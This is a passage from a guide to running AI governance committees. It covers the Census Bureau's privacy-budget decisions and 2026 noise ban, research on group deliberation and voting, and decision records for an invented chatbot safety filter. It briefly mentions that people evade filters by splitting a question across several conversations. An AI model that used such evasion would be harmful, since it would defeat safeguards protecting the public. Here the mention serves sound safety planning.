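The county comparison is reassuring, but for blocks the noise is half as large as an error that was already big for such a small place. Both comparisons concern total population, so they are little help in judging the noise in narrower counts, such as the number of Asian adults on a block. The final settings used a larger privacy-loss budget, so they should have produced less noise than the settings compared here.

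#### What users changed

The Bureau asked for comments by late May, and the committee made its decision on 8 June. The next day, the Census Bureau (2021) published a press release listing the main complaints and its responses.

| What data users wanted | What the Bureau did | Extra ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Better figures for tribal areas and others that fit the hierarchy badly | Regrouped blocks to match those areas | No |
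| Less difference in error between large and small places, and between diverse and uniform ones | Changed the correction step | No |
| More accurate figures on race and ethnicity | Gave them more of the budget | Yes |
| More accurate figures for towns and neighbourhoods | Regrouped blocks and added budget | Yes |
| More accurate figures on occupied homes | Raised the housing budget | Yes |
| Nearly perfect figures for every block | Refused, because it would have defeated the protection | – |

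The first two changes cost no privacy at all, because they improved the design and left the budget alone.

Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, said the decisions struck "the best balance" between usable statistics and the duty of confidentiality. The press release gives reasons for the changes but no vote count. Users then asked for a way to judge how the settings would affect accuracy, and the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* (2021) provided error figures about three weeks after the decision. Outsiders had commented in detail on 10.3, but they saw the measured effects of 17.14 only after it was final.

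All six requests in the table are for more accuracy. Data users know which statistics they would lose, but the people the noise protects, like those a biology filter protects, have little reason to write in. The officials on the committee, who had to represent them, raised ε at each stage.

### The case that 17.14 gives too little privacy

With a factor of 28 million, the formal guarantee would still hold if an attacker went from a one-in-a-million guess about someone to more than 96% certainty. *Impressions of differential privacy for supreme court justices* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives 0.001 as an example of a typical small value for ε, and by that standard 17.14 offers hardly any protection.

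In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines defends the choice on practical grounds. He argues that the Bureau compared several methods that stopped the reconstruction attack and picked the one that kept the statistics most useful. The Bureau then set ε to maximize accuracy at an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain an impressive guarantee. This is a reasonable way to use a worst-case bound if somebody measures the actual risk.

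JASON's scientists considered the theory sound, but wrote that the effect of the chosen settings on the risk of disclosure was "not well quantified". They could not tell whether the protection was sufficient. The committee had a numerical target for accuracy but no comparable target for privacy.

JASON recommended experiments that would fill this gap, such as testing how often an attacker can infer the race of someone who differs from most of their neighbours. The developer of an AI model can run a similar test by trying to recover training records from the finished model. A committee choosing ε should see the success rate of such attacks at each setting, next to the accuracy figures. Without it, members can see exactly how much accuracy they gain by raising ε, but have only a very loose limit on how much privacy is lost.

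### The case that it gives too little accuracy

Other critics thought the noise did too much damage, especially to small places. Wright and Irimata, who worked at the Bureau, tested the final settings on the 2010 census in *Empirical Study of Two Aspects of the Topdown Algorithm Output for Redistricting* (2021). The system met the 5-point standard for block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) with as few as 450 to 499 people, and for towns with as few as 200 to 249. No congressional or state legislative district failed. They compared the new figures with those published in 2010, which already contained errors from swapping.

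Their results for Loving County, Texas, show what happens below that size. The county had 82 residents in 2010, and the new system gave it 85. The total changed little, but the number of children went from 9 to 18, and the number of Hispanic residents fell from 18 to 13. Four racial categories that were empty in the published figures gained 12 people in total.

Part of the reason is the rule against negative counts. If the true count is zero, noise can raise it, but the correction step removes any noise that would lower it. Very small groups therefore tend to grow, and since the parts must add up to the total, larger groups tend to shrink. Averaging more runs would not remove this error, because it is a bias and not just random scatter.

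JASON suggested that the Bureau could have avoided some of the damage. The Bureau's older production software needed a complete set of invented individual records, so counts could not be negative. To create those records, the system also counted people in 2,016 detailed categories for every area, down to almost six million blocks. These counts used a large part of the privacy budget, although the Bureau never planned to publish them. JASON found this hard to justify. Some of the trade-off that the committee faced came from an internal software requirement, which members without a technical background can uncover by asking what each part of the budget is used for.

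Alabama sued to stop the new method but failed, and states drew their districts with the noisy data. Some critics changed their minds, including Steven Ruggles, who directs a large population database at the University of Minnesota. After years of tests, he was satisfied that the noise was too small to compromise the data. He said so in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*, an account of the political campaign that followed.

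### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, signed an order that forbids adding noise to any statistical product. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening (publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges) the preferred protection. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The duty of confidentiality stays the same. The order took effect immediately, without public comment (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026).

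The order's stated aim is to provide accurate and objective information. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* calls the order "a positive shift" and cites concerns that noise had made figures less accurate and less trustworthy. Brookings' *What's the noise?* explains that supporters also regard coarsening and withholding as more transparent, because readers can see when a figure is missing but not when noise has slightly changed it.

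Abowd, who had by then retired from the Bureau, told NPR that coarsening would certainly reduce detail drastically, and that most people who draw voting districts would find the result unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Desfontaines expects future statistics to be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. The Bureau agrees that small areas and groups may lose detail. Withholding tables is also the method the Bureau had largely abandoned by 1990.

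Some of the distrust behind the ban rested on a mistake. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that the privacy method had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. It could not have done so, because the state totals contained no noise.

#### Whose decision it was

A better argument for the government's right to intervene is that the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality is a matter of policy. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes a public session in August at which Bureau leaders answered questions about the order. Michael Hawes, who chaired it, said that finding the best balance was "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, added that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a judgement about acceptable risk.

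He is right about ε. No calculation could have shown the fifteen officials that 17.14 was better than 12 or 20, and voters can hold a cabinet secretary's government to account more easily than a committee of civil servants. This supports ordering the Bureau to give accuracy more weight. It is a weaker justification for banning a method, because statisticians can test which method gives the most accuracy for a given level of protection. Removing an option can't improve the best available trade-off and may worsen it. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* makes the related point that a policy ambition can exceed what a method can deliver.

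#### The effects so far

The first effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that local governments use to plan roads and schools. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the survey's 2025 results, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Bureau published the results at the end of October, about six weeks late, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that more detailed estimates, which normally come out in December, should follow in January 2027.

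Accounts of the permanent losses differ. Hart reports that Bureau leaders promised not to discontinue any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on attendees' notes from the same session, reports that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Both could be partly true, since a survey can continue under the same name with far fewer tables.

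### A new co-chair

In late July 2026, a new charter made the deputy director for data, policy and science the committee's co-chair, the news site Talking Points Memo reports. The post is a new one for a political appointee. Its holder, Michael Lachanski, was an adviser in the Commerce Department office responsible for the noise ban when the department issued it. The charter also gave seats to other political appointees and dropped a requirement to reject political influence. In August, the department removed "protection from inappropriate influence" from the hallmarks of scientific integrity in its policy, according to NPR's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference in census* (2026).

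Former staff disagreed about how the new members would affect the committee. One told Talking Points Memo that appointees can bring a fresh perspective and explain the administration's priorities. Another expected career officials to censor themselves in front of the appointees. If that happens, the committee will lose the frank technical advice that an appointee needs to make a good policy decision, and that loss may matter more than the appointees' votes.

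The ban came seven weeks before the new charter and did not depend on it. Experts told Talking Points Memo that the department had not put the ban through the committee, which they called unprecedented for such a large change. In 2021 the committee's decisions were binding inside the Bureau, but its authority came from the department, which could overrule it with a two-page order.

Hart reports that the committee must still review each proposed use of probabilistic rounding, a form of coarsening with a random element, and that the Bureau has excluded this method from the 2030 census. The Bureau plans to release test data for that census in 2027 and use the public's comments in decisions in 2028. A new president could revoke the order in January 2029 at the earliest, but by then the Bureau will have made many of those decisions without considering noise.

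## Deliberating and reaching a decision

Once members have read the paper on the options, an organisation could skip the meeting and collect their votes by email. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a small example of what it might lose. Three people have to decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others don't. Each person sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so a poll would produce three votes for "guilty". If they shared what they knew, they would find three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

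An organisation that puts a virologist, a doctor and an engineer on its AI governance committee chooses them because each knows things the others don't. Meeting lets them pool that knowledge, but groups often fail to do so.

### What groups leave unsaid

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person, so the four members together still had A's complete profile. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best option only by pooling its members' information.

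When every member had all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the information was split among members, 18% of 38 groups did, even though the researchers had warned participants that others might know things they didn't. In the version that favoured B, discussion made matters worse by raising support for B from 61% of members to 75%. The seven groups with split information that chose A all included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

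Stasser and Titus give two reasons why facts known to only one member often go unmentioned. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more people who might bring it up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. On a committee of nine, a fact known to everyone has a 96% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one person has a 30% chance. Adding members therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites findings that larger groups talk for longer and cover more of what everybody knows, but not necessarily more of what only one member knows.

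The same article cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from that meta-analysis. Decision quality correlated more strongly with how much of their members' unique information groups brought out (0.56) than with the share of the discussion they spent on it (0.25). A chair should therefore care more about getting each piece of unique information mentioned once than about discussing each one at length. Jarrett (2009) describes another meta-analysis, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which also found that groups that shared unique information made better decisions.

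Most of these participants were students, but experienced people don't seem to do better. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (*Quality of group decisions by board members*, 2021) gave a similar hiring task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight chose the best candidate. Eight other board members, who saw the complete profiles, had all picked that candidate on their own. In 35 groups, a majority favoured one candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose the majority's candidate. Members were nonetheless satisfied with how they had decided, and more confident groups were no more likely to be right.

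These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for a real committee. In both studies the organisers collected the information sheets before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* attributes most failures in its experiment to mistakes of recall. Other members can correct a misremembered fact only if they have read it too. Committee members can keep their papers in front of them. They also have weeks rather than fifteen minutes, although a busy member may not use that time.

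### A meeting in five steps

A committee can arrange its meeting so that members share facts that only some of them know before they settle on opinions. The timings below are suggestions for a committee of nine with two hours to make one difficult decision.

| Step | What members do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgement | Write down an answer to each question, a ranking of the options, and anything they know that others may not | 10 |
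| Facts | Take turns to report what they alone know, without stating a preference | 30 |
| Disagreements | Discuss the questions on which the written answers differ | 45 |
| Second judgement | Imagine that the decision has failed, then answer the same questions again in private | 10 |
| Decision | Vote, and agree on the reasons and conditions | 25 |

#### Why preferences should wait

Members should give their first answers to a secretary instead of reading them out. In four experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010, *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*) found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. Nicholson and colleagues report that 40% of face-to-face groups found the best option when they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. Mojzisch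 told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with an exchange of preferences. Many chairs prompt this exchange by asking everyone for their initial view.

Writing down a preference may also lead people to defend it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would still miss the best option after sharing every fact, simply because members interpret new facts in favour of their first choice. The form should therefore put the factual questions first and describe the ranking as provisional.

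The secretary can tell the chair whether members agree without revealing who thinks what. Early agreement is a reason to slow down. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) shows this with an experiment on 135 groups of three, formed according to what members privately preferred before they met.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
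|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had complete information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, because groups that disagreed talked longer and mentioned more of the information. In one group that agreed from the start, members compared preferences, found that they matched, and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. Coffeng and colleagues saw no such benefit. None of their seven groups in which every member preferred a different candidate chose the best one, but seven groups are too few to outweigh the larger experiment.

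#### Getting the facts out

The chair can open the second step by stating each member's expertise, such as "Dr Patel sees patients with rare diseases". Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups shared information better and made better decisions when it was clearer who knew what. If nine members share thirty minutes, each has a little over three, which is enough for a doctor to report that the current filter refused four of her last ten questions about rare diseases. She should bring the ten questions so that nobody has to rely on her memory.

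If no one disagrees, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whether or not they believe the argument. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Coffeng and colleagues gave 21 groups a procedure, either assigning each member a candidate to speak for or having the group fill in a table of pros and cons. Three of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without a procedure. Members of the groups with a procedure still felt they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully, so a committee can't judge its method by how thorough the meeting felt.

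#### Judging again

Before the second private judgement, the chair can ask members to imagine that a year has passed and the decision has gone badly wrong, and to write down why. In this exercise, often called a premortem, members take the failure as given and explain only its causes, so they can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of it in a hiring task and found that it improved both information sharing and the final choice.

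Comparing members' written answers from before and after the discussion shows whether it changed anyone's mind. If no answers changed after 45 minutes, either the evidence was already clear or members weren't listening, and the chair should find out which before calling a vote.

The evidence for this sequence comes from separate experiments on its steps. Coffeng and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found no technique with a solid effect on the quality of decisions. Having members withhold their preferences until they have shared the facts seems to be the best-supported step, and it takes almost no effort.

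### Estimates by the Delphi method

When the committee needs a number that nobody can measure, such as the chance that outsiders will bypass a new filter within a month, members can estimate it using the Delphi method. *Individuals vs. BARD* lists the method's defining features. Participants answer anonymously, so a powerful or dogmatic colleague has less influence. They see the group's answers and can revise their own over several rounds, and an organiser then combines the results.

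Suppose nine members give estimates of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The median, or middle value, is 10%. The organiser circulates the estimates and the reasons for them, without names. The member who gave 60% explains that people already get past a similar filter by splitting a question across three conversations. In the second round, the median rises to 40%. If the organiser had only averaged the first estimates, the result would have been about 17%, and the other members would not have seen the most important reason.

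*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments on the method. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The experiments gave no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Many used simplified versions of Delphi, so their results may not apply to a panel of specialists who explain their answers at length.

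Agreement in the last round of a Delphi process doesn't prove that the answer is right, because people may converge when they get tired of disagreeing with the group. The organiser should report the range along with the median. Delphi works better for estimates than for value judgements, which have no correct answer to converge on.

### Going back to the analysts

Members often discover during the discussion that they need a test nobody has run. The US National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* proposed an "analytic-deliberative process" that allows for this. Analysis uses systematic methods to establish facts, and deliberation is discussion among specialists, officials and the people the decision affects. Members first discuss which questions matter, then analysts work on those questions, and then members discuss the results and may ask for more analysis.

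The Council distinguished getting the science right from "getting the right science", which means studying the questions that people need answered. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic chemical, drawing on an estimated $1 billion of research. Scientists still disagreed about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. The National Academies point out that even if they had agreed, a town would have had only part of what it needed to decide whether to accept a waste incinerator. Residents might also ask why a place with several toxic sites should get another.

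In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials postponed the definitive risk analysis of a planned incinerator until after test burns. Neighbours feared that by then the owners would have spent so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the tests found. A committee that first sees an AI model a week before its launch has the same difficulty refusing to approve it.

For the biology filter, the process could take two meetings. At the first, the doctor asks how often the filter refuses questions about rare diseases, and the virologist asks whether it catches a dangerous request in an attached file. The engineers spend two weeks testing both. At the second meeting, the committee learns that most of the refusals come from one rule, and someone suggests changing only that rule. The engineers have to test that change too before anyone votes on it.

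Few decisions deserve this much effort, so the Council recommended a standard procedure for routine cases, provided that a broad group helps design it and reviews it from time to time. The Council expected, without having measured it, that the full process would save at least as much time and money as it used by preventing later disputes. The National Academies also concede that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples and that success had no clear definition.

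### Scores and weights

If the facts are reasonably clear and members still disagree, they may be weighing the same considerations differently. Multi-criteria decision analysis makes these differences visible. Members score each option on several criteria, give each criterion a weight so that the weights sum to 1, and add up the weighted scores.

Suppose option X scores 90 for safety and 40 for usefulness, and option Y scores 60 and 80. If safety has a weight of w, usefulness has a weight of 1 − w, and the totals are:

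X = 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

Y = 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w

| Weight on safety | X | Y | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 72 | Y |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 68.6 | 68.6 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 75 | 66 | X |

The totals are equal when 70w = 40, so the ranking changes at a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Two members with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 don't need to resolve their difference, because both prefer X. Members with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 differ by much less but prefer different options, so their disagreement is the one to discuss.

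A weight means little without the scale it applies to. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of dangerous requests that a filter stops. An analyst might reasonably decide that no filter below 50% is worth considering and rescale the scores so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. X's safety score then falls from 90 to 80 and Y's from 60 to 20, although the filters haven't changed. X now overtakes Y once the weight on safety exceeds 0.4. With equal weights, Y won by 70 to 65 on the old scale, but X wins by 60 to 50 on the new one.

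Members should therefore consider whether stopping 90% of dangerous requests instead of 60% is worth a fall in usefulness from 80 to 40, rather than how important safety is in the abstract. Anyone who thinks it is worth it prefers X, on either scale. The chair also needs to explain what the usefulness scores mean in practice, for example that a student would get full answers to eight in ten biology questions at 80 and four in ten at 40.

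Averaging members' weights can also select an option that most members don't prefer. If three members choose 0.5 and two choose 0.9, the average is 0.66 and X wins, although three of the five prefer Y. Members can also exaggerate their weights to pull the average their way. The median is 0.5, which gives Y and is much harder to manipulate. It is safer still to use the weights only to find where members disagree, and let them vote on the options themselves.

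The scores also contain errors. If X's true safety score is 80, the ranking flips at a weight of 2/3 instead of 4/7, and X's lead at 0.7 shrinks from nine points to two. An analyst should recalculate the totals with the highest and lowest plausible scores before members rely on a small lead.

### When a fixed limit should replace weighing

Adding up scores allows a large enough benefit to compensate for almost any danger. Suppose option Z scores 35 for safety and 100 for usefulness. With a safety weight of 0.4, Z gets 74 points and beats both X and Y. Members who find this unacceptable may think that no amount of usefulness can justify a safety score of 35. In that case, they need a minimum safety score rather than a different weight. If the committee sets the minimum at 50, it can exclude Z and weigh only X and Y.

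A limit makes sense when the harm would be catastrophic or impossible to undo, when the law already forbids it, or when small benefits to millions of people would otherwise outweigh severe harm to a few. A committee that expects pressure to launch has a further reason to set a limit early, since members can more easily agree to require a test when they don't yet know that the model has failed it.

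Limits can be arbitrary for options that score close to them. An option that scores 51 passes and one that scores 49 fails, although the difference may be within the test's margin of error. For a serious danger, the committee should compare the limit with the low end of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. Too many limits can also rule out every option. If the committee demanded at least 80 for safety and 70 for usefulness, X, Y and Z would all fail. Members must then be willing to launch nothing until the engineers produce something better, because if they relax a limit whenever it gets in the way, they are only giving that criterion a very large weight.

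A limit on one side of a trade-off can also give that side an advantage, as the Census Bureau's accuracy target may have done.

### Four ways to decide

The charter should state which of four rules the committee uses for which decisions.

| Rule | Votes needed out of nine | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | Settles any yes-or-no question if everyone votes | One person's doubt can decide a dangerous release |
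| Two-thirds majority | 6 | A decision needs broad support | Four members can block it |
| Consensus | 9, or no objections | The people who must carry out the decision have all accepted it | One member can block it, and tired members may give in |
| Decision by the chair | 1, after hearing the others | Fast, and one person is clearly responsible | The members' knowledge counts only if the chair listens |

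A simple majority suits decisions the committee can easily reverse, such as a small change to a filter's threshold. A two-thirds majority is better for publishing a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, because the company can't recall them. The charter has to specify whether the two-thirds majority is needed to approve publication or to stop it.

Seeking consensus may worsen a decision or prevent one. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups that valued independent criticism did better on a hidden profile task than groups that valued agreement. Coffeng and colleagues required unanimity, and five of their 47 groups had not reached it when time ran out. The threshold for consensus also varies. The *7th SOSORT consensus paper*, on treating curvature of the upper back, counted 51% to 74% agreement as "weak consensus" because its specialists agreed on so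 little. A committee that wants consensus should decide beforehand what counts as an objection and how long it will wait for agreement.

A decision by the chair is more defensible if the chair speaks last in the discussion and sees the second set of private judgements before deciding. A chair who overrules seven of eight colleagues may be right, but should have to explain the decision.

#### Three or more options

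A simple majority settles a choice between two options but may not settle one between three. Suppose four of the nine members want the strict filter A, three want no filter and two want the milder filter B. Everyone who wants A or no filter has B as their second choice. If each member votes only for their favourite, A wins with four votes and B comes last. But in separate votes, B would beat A by five to four and no filter by six to three. Eliminating the option with the fewest first choices before voting again would also remove B.

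The committee can ask members to rank the options, then use the rankings to compare each pair of options. If the options differ only in strictness and each member prefers options closer to their own favourite, one option will always beat all the others when the number of members is odd. If the options differ in several ways, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The charter needs a rule for that case, such as keeping the existing arrangement until members have discussed the three options again.

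### The order of the votes

Committees often break a decision into questions, and the outcome may depend on which question they vote on. Suppose three members have agreed to hold back a release if, and only if, the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak.

| Member | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards weak? | Hold the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
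| Security specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The committee contradicts itself even though each member is consistent. It finds that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are weak, which under its own rule means holding the release, yet it votes to go ahead. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always avoid it if the procedure accepts every consistent combination of opinions, gives all members equal influence and treats every question in the same way.

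The committee puts the release on hold if it votes on the two factual questions and applies its rule, but approves the release if it votes only on whether to release the model. A chair who knows how the members are leaning could get either result by choosing the order of votes, so the charter should fix that order in advance.

The choice also affects which kind of mistake the committee is likely to make. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right on each factual question, independently of the others.

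| The true situation | Chance of a hold if members vote on the two questions | Chance of a hold if they vote only on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, weak safeguards | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two is true | 17% | 11% |
| Neither is true | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the questions stops more of the releases that the committee should stop, but also more of those it should allow. Real members share papers and talk to each other, so their errors won't be independent and the percentages will differ. Still, if a dangerous release would do much more harm than a needless delay, the committee has a good reason to vote on the questions first.

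Voting on each point also gives the committee a coherent explanation. A committee that voted only on the release could not publish its majority view on each point without appearing to contradict itself. The disadvantage is that two of the three members must accept a hold neither wanted. A member who foresees this might vote dishonestly on a question of fact. The engineer, for instance, could get the model released by saying that it is harmless.

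A reasonable procedure is to vote on the facts, apply the rule, and then ask members whether they accept the result. If a majority objects, the committee should discuss why. The engineer may think the safeguards are barely adequate, or all three members may realise that the rule is wrong and that a sufficiently dangerous model should wait even with good safeguards. If the rule is wrong, they can openly change it for the next case. The charter should specify which vote decides the present case, and if the danger is serious, it should be the vote on the facts.

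### When there is no time for a meeting

A committee still needs several kinds of knowledge in an emergency, but fewer people can supply it in time. In the invented chatbot service with 100 dangerous requests a day, filter B normally misses 20. If somebody published a trick that made it miss 80 a day, the filter would let through 420 more dangerous requests than usual if the committee waited a week for its next meeting.

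The charter can give emergency powers to three people, such as the chair, the security specialist and someone who knows the users, with a named deputy for each. On a half-hour call, each can write down a judgement before anyone speaks, then report the facts that only they have. The other two then advise the chair, who decides. This keeps the most useful parts of the longer meeting. If the chair can't be reached within an hour, the deputy should decide, because waiting for a quorum would give an attacker more time.

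The group should prefer measures it can undo, such as blocking a topic or suspending a feature. Any emergency measure should expire after a fixed period, perhaps seven days, unless the full committee renews it. Loosening a safeguard is rarely urgent, but it can be, for example if a filter stops hospital staff from using a system they depend on.

The three also need to rehearse. An hour practicing with an invented incident will show whether the deputies have the right phone numbers and whether the engineers can switch off one feature without shutting down the whole service.

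### When members cannot agree

The chair should first ask each side what evidence would change its mind. The doctor might accept the stricter filter if it refused fewer than 1% of clinical questions, and the virologist might accept the milder one if it caught 90% of dangerous requests. The engineers then know what to test. Both sides should commit to these figures before the results arrive.

If no evidence would change anyone's mind, the disagreement is probably about values, and more data will only delay the decision. A new option may help. The doctor wants clinicians to get answers, and the virologist doesn't want strangers to get them, so a separate service for verified clinicians might satisfy both. The National Research Council described a project on Florida's Everglades in which more than 100 scientists started from the condition they wanted the ecosystem to be in. They came up with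 policies that nobody had considered and that might be more acceptable than the existing choices.

Choosing a threshold halfway between two proposals is less reliable, because it may block too many of the doctor's questions and still allow the requests that worry the virologist. The committee should test a compromise like any other option before adopting it.

A trial can also break a deadlock if the potential harm is small and reversible. The committee might apply the milder filter to 5% of users for a month and end the trial early if the filter misses more than a set number of harmful requests. A trial is a poor compromise when the risk is catastrophic, because a month without a disaster provides almost no evidence about an event that was unlikely in any given month.

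If none of this works, the members should vote under the charter's rule. If no option gets enough votes, the charter's default takes effect, whether that means keeping the existing safeguard or delaying the launch. The committee can also refer the question to the executives or directors who can overrule it. It should send them both positions, each in words its own supporters have approved, and the points everyone agrees on. A director who reads that the doctor and the virologist accept the same error rates, and differ only on how many refused patients are acceptable to prevent one misuse, can decide that question without repeating the whole discussion.

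## Recording decisions, reopening them and checking the committee

A director who has to settle a disagreement needs a written account of it. The members will need one too, a year later, when some of them have left and a new engineer asks why the chatbot uses filter B. Minutes often leave the reason unclear. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, read the minutes of 47 reviews by British medical ethics committees and found no clear reason why similar discussions had led to different decisions. Some minutes reported no issues under a heading, then listed an issue of that kind among the reasons for the decision.

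A decision record is a separate document of one or two pages that states what the committee chose, why, and what would lead it to reconsider.

### What to write down

American federal agencies already have to keep a similar record for any AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, requires them to assess such a system before using it. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, costs and likely effects on the public, and includes a schedule for reassessment. Someone who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

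The signature matters because nine people who accept a risk jointly can each assume that somebody else has thought hardest about it. But OMB lets agency heads delegate the acceptance of risk, so the signatory could be an official too junior to refuse. The signatory should have the authority to stop the launch.

OMB's minimum list doesn't require an agency to record disagreement among the officials who decided, or the options they rejected, apart from a comparison with the agency's existing process. A committee needs to record both, because if circumstances change it can start with the rejected options, and the people who voted against a decision have often already described how it could fail.

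Here is a completed record for the invented chatbot service that had to choose between two filters and no filter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and options | From 1 March the public chatbot will use filter B. The committee rejected filter A and no filter. |
| Evidence | In January's tests, B stopped 80% of dangerous requests and A stopped 95%. On 10 million requests a day, B would wrongly block about 5,000 and A about 50,000. The service receives an estimated 100 dangerous requests a day, but the true number could be 10 or 1,000. |
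| Who bears the costs | Students, nurses and researchers whose questions B blocks; support staff, who will handle about 50 appeals a day; anyone harmed because of the 20 dangerous requests that B misses each day. |
| Reasons | A would wrongly block 3,000 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stopped. The majority would accept up to 1,000. |
| Dissent | Six members voted for B and three for A. The three think a catastrophe would be so bad that the limit of 1,000 is too low. They expect someone to publish a way round B by the summer. |
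| Residual risk accepted by | J. Harker, head of product, signed 20 February. |
| Reopen the decision if | (1) at least 23 of 500 randomly chosen blocked requests are dangerous; (2) B stops fewer than 150 of 200 new dangerous requests in a monthly test; (3) B blocks more than 7,500 requests a day for a week; or (4) it is 1 September. |

The first trigger follows from the reasons. If the service receives N dangerous requests a day, A stops 0.15N more of them than B and wrongly blocks about 45,000 more harmless requests. The majority should therefore switch to A when the number of extra harmless requests blocked per extra dangerous request stopped, 45,000 ÷ 0.15N, falls below 1,000. This happens when N exceeds 300. Nobody can count N directly, but staff can estimate it by checking a random sample of 500 requests that B has blocked. About 8 should be dangerous if N is 100, and about 23 if N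 is 300.

This check would fail if someone published a trick for getting past B. The filter would then block fewer dangerous requests, and the service would look safer than before. The monthly test covers that case, provided specialists keep adding the latest tricks. If B still stops 80% of dangerous requests, chance alone will set off the trigger about one month in 30. If its true rate has fallen to 70%, the test will detect the drop more than nine times in ten. A smaller test, with 20 requests and a limit of 15, would give a false alarm one month in five and miss the same drop about four times in ten.

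The third trigger concerns harmless requests. Without it, the committee would only ever reopen the decision to consider a stricter filter.

When a trigger is met, the chair should have to put the decision back on the agenda within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, but the committee should be free to keep or change it. The record should also include the name of whoever checks the numbers, preferably someone other than the head of product.

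### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

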